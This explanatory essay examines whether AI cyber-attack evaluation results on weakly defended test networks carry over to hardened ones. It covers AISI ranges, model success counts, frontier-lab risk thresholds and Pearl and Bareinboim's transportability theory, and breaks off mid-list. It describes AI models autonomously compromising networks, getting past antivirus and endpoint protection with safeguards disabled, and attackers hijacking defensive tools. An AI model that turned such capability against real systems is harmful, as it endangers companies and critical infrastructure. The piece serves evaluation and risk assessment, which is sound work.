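# When AI Capability Results on Easy Targets Carry Over to Hardened Ones

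## What counts as an easy target, a hardened target and a result that carries over?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. AI companies and government institutes use these tests to decide how closely to guard a model and whether to release it. Testers cannot attack a working bank or power company whenever a new model comes out, so they often build stand-ins, which tend to be easier to break into than the systems that matter most.

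The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, faced this problem in April 2026 after testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The model was the first to complete the whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have triggered security alerts. AISI therefore wrote that it could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

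### Targets and populations

The smallest cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, where the model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI notes that even expert-level tasks of this kind test particular skills in isolation. A cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence, requires a more sustained effort. The range called The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that they would take a human about 20 hours.

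An easy target has known weaknesses and few or no defences. A hardened target is one whose flaws somebody has reduced, whose controls are strong, or whose defenders watch and respond. Both definitions are based on features of the target rather than how often attackers beat it. If "easy" meant "often beaten", easier targets would fall more often by definition. Expected difficulty can also differ from actual results. Irregular, a company that tests AI models on offensive security work, sorted 226 challenges on real software and hardware by predicted difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model had a higher success rate on Hard challenges (39%) than on Medium ones (30%). Its success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, and it had no success on any Elite challenge.

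In statistics, the source population is the set of targets that the tested targets represent, and the target population is the set about which somebody wants a conclusion. "Target" in the second term means the population of interest, so a target population may consist of easy targets or hardened ones. For The Last Ones, the source population might be small company networks with weak defences and an attacker already inside, and the target population might be electricity companies with a staffed security team. Testers have to state both populations, and if they use only one range, they have to judge which population it represents.

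### Four kinds of hardening

"Hardened" covers at least four different things, and a system can have any of them without the others.

Some hardening removes flaws, as when owners install security updates and retire old software. Test designers often add flaws instead. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI's earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find, while Zero Energy, a harder range whose results AISI published in December 2026, had none. A target with no planted flaws can still have real ones. Irregular planted nothing in its 226 challenges, and GPT-6 Astra still found a previously unknown bug in a widely deployed database system, which was present even in the latest release at the time.

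Stronger configuration limits what an attacker gains from the flaws that remain. Configuration covers who may log in where, which machines can connect to each other and what traffic the network encrypts. In Irregular's tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code, but the testers had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Under ordinary settings, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

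Automated controls are programs that block or report suspicious activity without waiting for a person. The usual example is endpoint protection, which watches individual computers for malicious software and behaviour.

Human defenders can change the target during an attack. They can disconnect a machine or reset passwords, so the network an attacker faces in the tenth hour may not be the one it faced in the first. But defenders may not notice an attack. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, sent red teams (specialists who play the attacker) against two critical infrastructure organisations. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026), published in The Hacker News, reports that the red teams reached domain-level compromise at both, meaning control of the system that manages accounts across a network. Only one organisation's security team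 detected and contained the initial intrusion.

AISI's two ranges differ on three of these four counts. The table draws on AISI's descriptions, including *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and on Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Kind of hardening | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer flaws | Vulnerable, with a planted route | No planted route; security patches from before September 2026 |
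| Stronger configuration | Weak | Separate account systems for corporate, management and research use; a dedicated workstation for administrators; signed or encrypted internal traffic. One Windows protection for stored passwords was off, and a router had a mistake in its settings |
| Automated controls | None | Endpoint protection |
| People who detect and respond | None | None |

So Zero Energy is a hardened target by the definition above, but nobody tried to stop the two OpenAI models that later solved it. A claim about "hardened targets" that rests on Zero Energy therefore covers only the first three rows.

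There is some evidence that skill against one kind of hardening does not rise in step with skill against the rest, so it matters more which rows a test covers. Irregular also ran 22 short tasks in three areas. Between GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In evasion, the skill of getting past defences undetected, it rose only from 51% to 52%. These figures are rough because there were only 22 tasks, but the gains in the first two areas would have been a poor guide to the gain in evasion.

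### What the tests measure

A cyber evaluation measures a success rate under fixed conditions. These include the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and feeds results back to it, and the budget, usually counted in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a set of runs on The Last Ones that used an agent that alternates reasoning with actions, the attack tools of Kali Linux (an operating system for security testing), and up to 100 million tokens per run. These choices affect the score. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached the 100 million token limit, and expected it to do better with more tokens.

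A result also depends on the access a model starts with. In Zero Energy, the models began on a machine with a network connection but no login for the company's systems. Zorz reports that the faulty router then let a model disguise its traffic as coming from inside the range, which gave it a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the rate measures what the models can do without them, and the public versions may behave differently. The claim "This model can break into company networks" leaves out all of these conditions.

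The last condition is the set of targets. Write p(t) for the chance that a given model, with its scaffold, budget and starting access, succeeds against target t. The success rate over a population is the average of p(t) across all the targets in it. Running the model again on the same target gives a better estimate of p(t) for that one target. Only further targets give information about the average. Suppose testers draw m targets at random from the source population and run the model n times on each. The variance of their estimate, a measure of its likely error, is

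σ²/m + w/(mn)

where σ² is the variance of p(t) from one target to another, and w is the average of p(t)(1 − p(t)), the noise between runs on the same target. More runs shrink the second term and leave the first untouched. With one range, m is 1, and the data contain no information about σ² at all.

The Last Ones is a single task on one network. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 60% for its long-run success rate on that network. A thousand more attempts would narrow that range but wouldn't show how the model would do on another network. Irregular's 226 challenges are much better in this respect, but the population they represent may not be the one a decision-maker cares about. Irregular reported that the capabilities it saw did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

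Repeated runs also give two measures of success, the average success rate and the share of scenarios in which the model succeeds at least once. On ten long attack scenarios, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% but succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. Which figure is relevant depends on the defenders. If an attack works one time in five, an attacker who can make five independent attempts will get in at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the defenders notice the first failure and lock the attacker out, the probability drops back to 20%. On a range that nobody monitors, failed attempts have no consequences, so the "at least once" figure may considerably overstate how well the model would do against monitored targets.

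### Success rate and uplift

Uplift is the difference a model makes compared with a baseline, such as how much more often a human attacker succeeds with the model's help than with ordinary tools. Uplift and success rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose a competent attacker breaks into an easy network 90% of the time without the model and 95% of the time with it, and into a hardened network 2% of the time without it and 20% with it. The success rate is far lower on the hardened network, but the uplift is larger, at 18 percentage points against 5. A finding that models succeed less often on hardened targets is therefore no evidence that they add less danger there.

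AISI's tests on Zero Energy measured success rates for models working alone. As Zorz notes, AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker. Other evaluations are designed to measure uplift directly. In biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for models with dangerous capabilities, sets its High threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra (86 challenges solved) with GPT-5.6 Sol (34) shows how fast capability is growing, but uplift depends on what an attacker would use instead of the newer model, which may be the older one, a human expert or a free scanning tool.

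### When a result carries over

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal validity, which is whether a score reflects the capability it is supposed to measure, from external validity, which is whether that capability carries over to the setting where people will rely on the conclusion. A token limit that cuts a model off early can threaten internal validity if the claim is about the model's general ability to attack networks, or external validity if the claim is only about that model with that scaffold and budget.

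Whether a result on easy targets carries over to hardened ones is a question of external validity. The result carries over when it justifies a conclusion about hardened targets, even if the two success rates differ. That conclusion may be an estimate of the success rate on hardened targets, based on the easy-target result and the known differences between the two groups, or only a ceiling that the rate is unlikely to exceed.

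### Why the wording of a threshold matters

AI companies have tied decisions about security and deployment to claims about hardened targets. In cybersecurity, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI requires strong security controls for a model that reaches this threshold. It also requires safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before it uses the model internally on a large scale.

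The Critical threshold also has two alternative conditions. A model meets it if, with tools but no human intervention, it can develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't know about.) A model also meets it if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when the user supplies only a broad goal. At this level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

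Hardening appears in only one of the two routes to High, so a model could reach High through its skill at finding vulnerabilities. Both routes to Critical require a conclusion about hardened targets. The zero-day condition also includes the word "many", so it is a claim about a population of targets, and no number of runs on a single range can establish that.

Neither threshold specifies which of the four kinds of hardening a target must have. "Reasonably hardened" could describe a well-configured network that nobody monitors, or it could require a security team. OpenAI first rated a model as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), which explained the threshold to general readers in terms of "well-protected systems", a phrase that is just as ambiguous. The wording may change, since OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026),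 that it would revise the framework.

OpenAI has sometimes acted before the evidence was settled. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that scores for OpenAI's models on a capture-the-flag exercise, an easy target, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, in effect assuming that the result might carry over to hardened targets. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, the level above High, and it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Such caution is defensible when the alternative is to release a model that can break into a power company. But a developer that treats every easy-target success as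 a warning about hardened targets will sometimes stop work over a danger that doesn't exist.

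## What happened when AI models moved from easy test networks to hardened ones?

In 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one easy network and two hardened ones. The model completed the attack on the easy network in 7 of 10 attempts, but never on either hardened network. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the more difficult hardened network in every run that finished. Sol's success on the easy network did not carry over to the hardened ones, and its failures there didn't show that such networks would withstand the next generation of models.

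The table below counts only runs in which a model completed the whole attack. The later figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol on The Last Ones and Doing Life come from OpenAI's safety report on the model. The figure for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes from a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). GPT-6 Astra has 11 runs on Zero Energy because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

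| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps, weakly defended, planted route) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 |
| | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control, no defences) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
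| Doing Life (23 steps, some hardening) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (stronger controls, no planted route) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Even these counts are a little uncertain. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded three times on The Last Ones, while OpenAI's account of AISI's testing says it succeeded twice.

### From short tasks to The Last Ones

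The Last Ones is a network of about 20 machines divided into four subnets, or separate sections. Early models fell far short of completing it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the best single run reached step 22.

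In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps needed to take over the network. It completed all 32 in three of its ten runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, a little past halfway.

Skill on short capture-the-flag tasks did not fully carry over even to The Last Ones. On 70 short tasks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, about as good as Claude Opus 4.6. But on The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average and Opus 4.6 reached step 16. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has so few ranges. It also notes that whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for that step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan can't be determined from the record of its progress.

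Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts but did much worse on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and asks it to build a working attack, with the engine's ordinary protections largely in place. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. A model can therefore sometimes get through a network with a deliberately planted attack route while lacking a skill that a well-patched target might demand. One success in ten is thin evidence, but the strongest models were far ahead on both tests, so the tests at least clearly differ in how much skill they take to pass.

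### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. The best models released up to February 2026 completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average, and none got past the third.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are both easy targets by the definitions in the previous section. AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has access. Models solved Cooling Tower later, but it differs from The Last Ones in what the network is for and is no better defended.

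The first version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range distinguished by its industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, since the failure gave almost no evidence about that. The same mistake is easy to make with a hardened range, where a model may fail for reasons unrelated to the hardening.

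The newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts the difference might be noise. If the model had the same chance of success on both ranges, about 45%, a gap of at least three successes would turn up about a quarter of the time. The newer version's improvement over the older one on The Last Ones, from 3 successes to 6, is just as uncertain.

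Cooling Tower is useful mainly as a check on later comparisons. Easy networks vary in difficulty for reasons other than defence, so when a model does worse on a hardened network, some of the drop may be due to this variation. Two easy networks are too few to measure it.

### Doing Life

The closest comparison between an easy network and a hardened one is between The Last Ones and Doing Life, a less publicised range with 23 steps. According to OpenAI's report, Doing Life is better protected because every machine runs antivirus software (an automated control) and older network protocols are switched off (stronger configuration). The report nevertheless describes the two ranges as similar in difficulty overall.

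GPT-5.6 Sol solved The Last Ones in 7 of 10 attempts but Doing Life in none of 10. If it were equally likely to solve either network, a gap this large would occur only about 3 times in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation.

Although Sol completed none of its 10 attempts, it reached step 21 of 23 in three of them. The antivirus ran on every machine, so those three runs got through most of the attack in spite of it. What stopped them in the last two steps may have been the hardening, or it may have been a difficult step that would have stopped Sol on an unprotected network too. The other seven runs ended earlier, perhaps for other reasons.

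Sol's results on short tasks give some support to the first explanation, though they don't prove it. In Irregular's pre-release tests, which OpenAI's report summarises, Sol had an average success rate of 98% in simulated network attacks, 91% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only 56% in evading defences. A model with these scores should do well on The Last Ones, which has no defensive tools to evade, and worse on a network where every machine has antivirus, and the results fit that expectation.

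Doing Life also shows how an improvement on easy targets can look much smaller on hardened ones. By OpenAI's figures, successes on The Last Ones rose from 2 in 10 with GPT-5.5 to 7 in 10 with Sol. On Doing Life, the number of runs that reached step 21 rose from 1 to 3, which could easily be chance, and Sol still didn't finish. The results on The Last Ones alone would make Sol look far more dangerous than GPT-5.5.

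### Zero Energy

AISI then made several more difficult ranges, with advice from the British government's cybersecurity agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest so far is Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network that had gone through a security design review and threat modelling, in which designers work out in advance how somebody might attack. The aim was to test whether a model could find a way in that nobody had planted.

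Both Astra models could hack a hardened network. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run on The Last Ones at roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed that range in AISI's April tests. So stronger controls did not necessarily make a successful attack expensive.

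AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which EconoTimes calls the control model, failed in every attempt. Its failures rule out the possibility that Zero Energy was so badly built that any capable model would have gotten through. A router fault gave the models a head start, but if the fault was also present in Sol's runs, the head start was not enough by itself.

Tests on easy targets would have been a poor guide to the size of this jump. Sol already scored 95.0% on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, with a margin of error of 9.8 points, so a later model could improve on that score by at most five points. On Zero Energy, the success rate rose from zero to 100% of completed runs. AISI had predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the most capable models apart.

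A small improvement on each step can also produce a large improvement on a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance q of getting through each, and a failure at any step ends the run. The chance of completing the attack is then q³². With q at 95%, the model completes the attack 19% of the time, and with q at 99% it does so 72% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of four percentage points. A failed step doesn't always end a real attack, since a model on an unmonitored network can usually try the step again. Still, the arithmetic helps to explain how models can go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding within one generation.

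The Zero Energy result doesn't isolate the effect of hardening, because almost everything about the target differs from The Last Ones. Zero Energy adds three kinds of hardening at once, the attacker starts from a different position, and the network itself is different. Sol's fall from 7 in 10 to nothing is the combined effect of all these changes. The missing route might explain almost all of the fall and the endpoint protection hardly any, or the other way round.

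The test also overstates how capable the models' public versions would be against defended companies, because of the lack of responders, the router fault and the disabled safeguards.

The effect of network size is harder to judge. AISI said its earlier ranges are smaller and simpler than real company networks. A bigger network gives the attacker more to search through and more chances to get lost. But it also has more machines and accounts that somebody may have set up badly, and an attacker may need only one of them. It is unclear which matters more, and the answer probably depends on the company.

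### Hardened software

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol contain a similar comparison for software rather than networks. Sol succeeded 96.7% of the time on 63 public capture-the-flag challenges, which OpenAI had picked because an earlier model seldom solved them. OpenAI then tested Sol on widely used, hardened software projects, including browsers, in an evaluation called VulnLMP. Sol had a large amount of computing power and could pursue many lines of investigation at once, some of which it continued for days.

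Sol did not produce a complete working attack. According to OpenAI, it found real crashes, reproduced them and worked out their causes. In some cases it gained limited control over how the program used its memory, which is a building block for an attack. In one of these cases, GPT-5.5 had only managed to crash the program. OpenAI thought Sol lacked the judgement to decide which leads deserved sustained effort and to turn a crash into something an attacker could use.

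The skills that capture-the-flag challenges test carried over in part. Sol was still good at searching and diagnosing when the software was hardened, but the attack failed at a later stage that the easier challenges had not tested to the same degree. OpenAI took the partial successes in this evaluation as evidence that Sol belonged at the High level, and the absence of a complete attack as evidence against rating it Critical.

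That second conclusion was reasonable for Sol, but two months after Sol's release, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. A failure two steps from the end of a range, or at the last stage of building an attack, is less reassuring than a failure at the start, because the next model needs less improvement to succeed.

### Adding defenders

None of AISI's published results on these ranges involves people or programs that fight back. Other researchers have run experiments that do.

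In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI agents defended the network while it was under attack and cut the attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%. Some defenders stopped every attack, on networks where far more attacks would have succeeded without them, while others stopped fewer than half. A claim that a model can or cannot beat "defended networks" therefore needs to specify the defenders.

In a June 2026 study, attackers compromised a simulated enterprise network in all 10 trials and a simulated military network in none of 10. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so something about the military network protected it. But the networks differed in more than one way, and ten trials on each can't show which differences were responsible. Someone who had tested only the enterprise network and expected the same result on the military one would have been wrong in every trial.

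In 8 of the 10 enterprise trials in the same study, the attackers took over a defensive tool and used it themselves. Defensive tools often need wide access to the machines they protect, and an attacker who controls the tool gains that access. Adding a defence can therefore give attackers another route, and a forecast that assumes added defences can only lower the attackers' success rate could underestimate it. The finding doesn't establish that the network would have been safer without the tool. The attackers also won the other two trials, so they evidently had other ways to succeed, and the tool may have hindered them before they captured it.

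### Which comparisons change one thing

Most of these results compare two situations that differ in several ways at once.

| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | The model |
| *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with and without defender agents | The presence of defenders |
| Newer Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | The network and its purpose, with no hardening on either |
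| GPT-5.6 Sol on The Last Ones and Doing Life | Antivirus, older protocols, the number of steps and the rest of the network |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on The Last Ones and Zero Energy | Nearly everything about the target |
| The enterprise and military ranges | The whole network, including its defences |

The first comparison in the table is the cleanest, but it can't show the effect of hardening because both models faced the same hardening. It does show that the newer model is much better at attacking this particular network. A dozen runs are plenty to establish that, but they provide little evidence about other networks.

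*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is the most useful source on the effect of human-like opposition, since it changes the defenders. The best evidence on the effect of passive controls is Sol's drop between The Last Ones and Doing Life, because the model is the same and OpenAI's report treats the ranges as comparable in difficulty. But two controls changed together, and the network's layout and chain of steps also differed. In transportability theory, each of these differences would get its own selection node, a mark on a causal graph showing where two populations may differ. A single before-and-after figure can't show how much each difference contributed to the drop.

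Two tests of the same named model may not involve the same attacker either. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on real software and hardware in Irregular's pre-release test, and 34 from a somewhat larger set in Irregular's later comparison with GPT-6 Astra. A different set of challenges, scaffold or budget can change a score enough to be mistaken for the effect of a defence.

A fairly simple experiment is still needed to show what the antivirus on Doing Life contributed. AISI could run GPT-5.6 Sol on the same network, with the same tools and token budget, but with the antivirus switched off. If Sol still stopped at step 21, something other than the antivirus was stopping it.

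## What must two target populations share for a result to carry over?

Two populations must share the mechanisms that the result depends on, except for differences that measurements can correct for. Transportability theory is a way to work out which mechanisms those are and which measurements would be enough. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim began publishing it in 2011.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complained that most of the literature listed "threats", meaning things that might go wrong when somebody applies a result elsewhere. AISI's warning that its early ranges had no defenders is a threat in this sense. Researchers can publish warnings safely, but they invite criticism if they state the assumptions that would justify a conclusion. So, Pearl and Bareinboim wrote, researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".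 Their theory provides a language for stating those assumptions. Most of their examples are medical, but the mathematics is not specific to medicine.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In Pearl and Bareinboim's running example, X is a treatment, Y is its outcome and Z is a person's age. Arrows run from age to treatment (older people seek it more often), from age to outcome, and from treatment to outcome. Each variable's value is a function of its direct causes and of background factors outside the graph, and the analyst doesn't have to know the function. Leaving out an arrow from one variable to another means assuming that the first has no direct effect on the second. A dashed, two-headed arrow stands for an unrecorded common cause of both variables.

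The notation do(x) stands for an intervention that sets X to the value x. P(y | x) is the share of people with outcome y among those who happened to take treatment x, while P(y | do(x)) is the share there would be if everyone received x. The two can differ a lot. If older people take a drug more often and recover less often, people on the drug may do worse than everyone else even though it helps them. Formally, do(x) replaces the function that normally determines X with the constant x and leaves every other function alone, which erases the arrows into X on the graph. A randomised trial does the same in practice, because chance rather than age determines who gets the treatment.

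### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal graph that covers two populations. Researchers have run an experiment in the source population and want a conclusion about the target population, where they can only observe. The analyst adds a selection node, a square labelled S, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. A variable's mechanism includes the function that determines it and the distribution of the background factors that feed into it. An asterisk marks quantities in the target population, so P*(y | do(x)) is the result the experiment would have had in the target population.

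Adding a selection node to a variable only allows for a difference between the two populations. Leaving it out is the stronger claim, because it assumes that the mechanism behind that variable is the same in both. Suppose a trial was run in Los Angeles, the target is New York, and the only selection node points to age. The analyst is then claiming that 70-year-olds in New York would respond to the treatment just as 70-year-olds in Los Angeles did. An analyst who puts a selection node on every variable claims no similarity, so the Los Angeles trial is useless for New York and any conclusion has to come from New York's own data.

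Pearl and Bareinboim define a causal effect as transportable if the source's data and the target's observational data uniquely determine the effect in the target in every model that fits the diagram. They call the special case where the effect is the same in both populations "direct" transportability.

### Reweighting by a measured difference

In the simplest adjustment, the populations differ only in a pre-treatment effect modifier, a feature that is already fixed before treatment and changes how well the treatment works. Los Angeles and New York differ in age, and the trial in Los Angeles measured success separately for each age group. The transport formula is

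P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where Σz means adding up over all values of z. The analyst takes the success rate for each age group from the Los Angeles trial and weights it by that group's share of New York's population.

Suppose the treatment works for 80% of younger people and 40% of older people. If half of Los Angeles is older, the trial's success rate is 60%. If three-quarters of New York is older, the formula gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40%, or 50%. The same calculation with x set to "no treatment" gives the baseline, and subtracting that from 50% gives the treatment's effect, the medical counterpart of uplift.

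Demographers have made adjustments of this kind for about a century. The selection diagram adds a reason to believe that the success rates within each age group are the same in both cities. That depends on having no selection node on the outcome and, as the separation test below shows, no hidden common cause of age and outcome. Researchers have used repeated field experiments to test how close such adjustments come to the truth in practice.

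### When the measured variable is only a proxy

Now suppose that nobody recorded age, but both cities have data on language proficiency. Proficiency has no effect on the treatment or its outcome, and is related to them only because it depends on age. New Yorkers are more proficient on average, but that alone does not justify reweighting by proficiency as one would by age.

Whether the Los Angeles result applies to New York depends on why the cities differ. If New Yorkers are the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn the language younger, the difference has no bearing on the treatment, and the result applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the overall result changes.

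Suppose the success rates are still 80% and 40%, and that 20% of younger people and 80% of older people in Los Angeles are proficient, so that half the city is proficient. The treatment works for 48% of proficient people, most of whom are older, and for 72% of the rest. In New York, 65% of people are proficient. Reweighting by proficiency gives 0.65 × 48% + 0.35 × 72%, or about 56%.

If New Yorkers simply learn earlier, the correct figure is 60%. If proficiency depends on age in the same way as in Los Angeles, then three-quarters of New Yorkers must be older and the correct figure is 50%. The reweighted estimate is wrong either way, and we can't tell from the proficiency figures whether it is too low or too high. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion rather than a statistical one. On the diagram, the two explanations differ only in whether the selection node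 points to proficiency or to age, and choosing between them requires knowledge of the two cities.

In the same way, adjusting for an easily measured feature of a target may make the estimate worse if that feature is only correlated with what makes the target hard.

### When populations differ partway between treatment and outcome

Sometimes the difference lies in a variable on the path from treatment to outcome. A drug might lower cholesterol and thereby prevent heart disease, for example, but lower it less often in the target population. Here the formula is

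P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

and the weights are the values of Z among people in the target population who took treatment x.

Suppose that in the trial, cholesterol fell in 80% of treated patients. Of these, 90% stayed healthy, compared with 60% of those whose cholesterol did not fall. Overall, 84% of treated patients stayed healthy. In the target population, cholesterol falls in only half of those who take the drug, so the formula gives 75%. An analyst who used the age formula by mistake would weight by cholesterol in the whole target population, where most people don't take the drug. If cholesterol fell in only 20% of that population, the estimate would be far too low, at 66%.

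The formula is valid under three conditions. First, the outcome must depend on the treatment and Z in the same way in both populations, though Z may respond differently to the treatment. Second, no hidden factor can affect both Z and the outcome. Third, in the target population, no hidden factor can affect both Z and who takes the treatment. Otherwise, the cholesterol levels of people who chose the drug wouldn't reliably show how it affects cholesterol in the whole population.

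A small experiment in the target population can replace the last condition. Pearl and Bareinboim note that researchers can often run a second randomised trial that measures only the intermediate variable. The researchers would randomly assign some people to take the drug and measure cholesterol a few weeks later, instead of waiting years to see who develops heart disease.

*Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) describes a similar case from development economics. Pilot programmes often employ unusually well-qualified staff, who are hard to find when the programme expands. Adopting the programme affects results through how carefully staff carry it out, so the correct weights for the pilot results come from the level of care in the places that adopt it later.

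### The separation test

You can test whether a set of measurements is enough by tracing paths on the diagram. A path is any chain of arrows connecting two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. A path can make the nodes at its two ends statistically related unless something blocks it.

A variable in the middle of a chain (A → B → C), or one that causes both its neighbours (A ← B → C), lets information through until the analyst conditions on it, which means comparing only cases where it has the same value. A collider, a variable that both its neighbours cause (A → B ← C), blocks the path unless the analyst conditions on it or on something it causes. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but if you know that at least one came up tails and then learn that the first was heads, you can infer that the second was tails.

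To apply the test, the analyst erases the arrows into X and looks at every path from a selection node to the outcome Y. A set of variables is S-admissible if conditioning on it and on X blocks all those paths. The treatment then has the same effect in both populations within groups that share the same values of these variables. If the variables are all pre-treatment, such as age, the analyst can use the first transport formula. If the treatment affects some of them, the analyst also needs to know how they respond to it in the target population.

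A selection node that points only to X does not prevent a result from carrying over, because it affects Y only through X, and the experiment fixes X. For example, two cities may differ in how eagerly people seek a treatment without this affecting what the treatment would do if everyone received it.

One hidden factor can be enough to fail the test. Hünermund and Bareinboim illustrate this with a trial in Vadodara and Mumbai, India, that gave schools an extra teacher to tutor children who had fallen behind. The programme improved maths scores about equally in both cities but language scores less in Mumbai. The original researchers attributed the smaller language gain to better reading skills in Mumbai at the start, as families there were wealthier on average and schools better equipped.

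Suppose an analyst has only the Vadodara results and wants to predict Mumbai's. If the cities differ only in family income, the path is S → income → test scores. Conditioning on income blocks this path, so reweighting by income works. But if an unrecorded factor, such as parents' education, affects both income and scores, income becomes a collider on a second path, S → income ← education → scores, and conditioning on income opens that path. Parents on a given income in the richer city may have had less schooling than parents on the same income in the poorer one, so their children may respond differently. One of the two paths is therefore open whether or not the analyst conditions on income. Hünermund and Bareinboim report that no other method can in general recover the Mumbai result from the same information.

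### do-calculus and completeness

The separation test handles many diagrams. For more complicated ones, analysts use do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule has a precise condition, which the analyst checks by erasing certain arrows and looking for open paths. Roughly, the rules are:

1. An analyst can drop an observation that gives no further information about the outcome.
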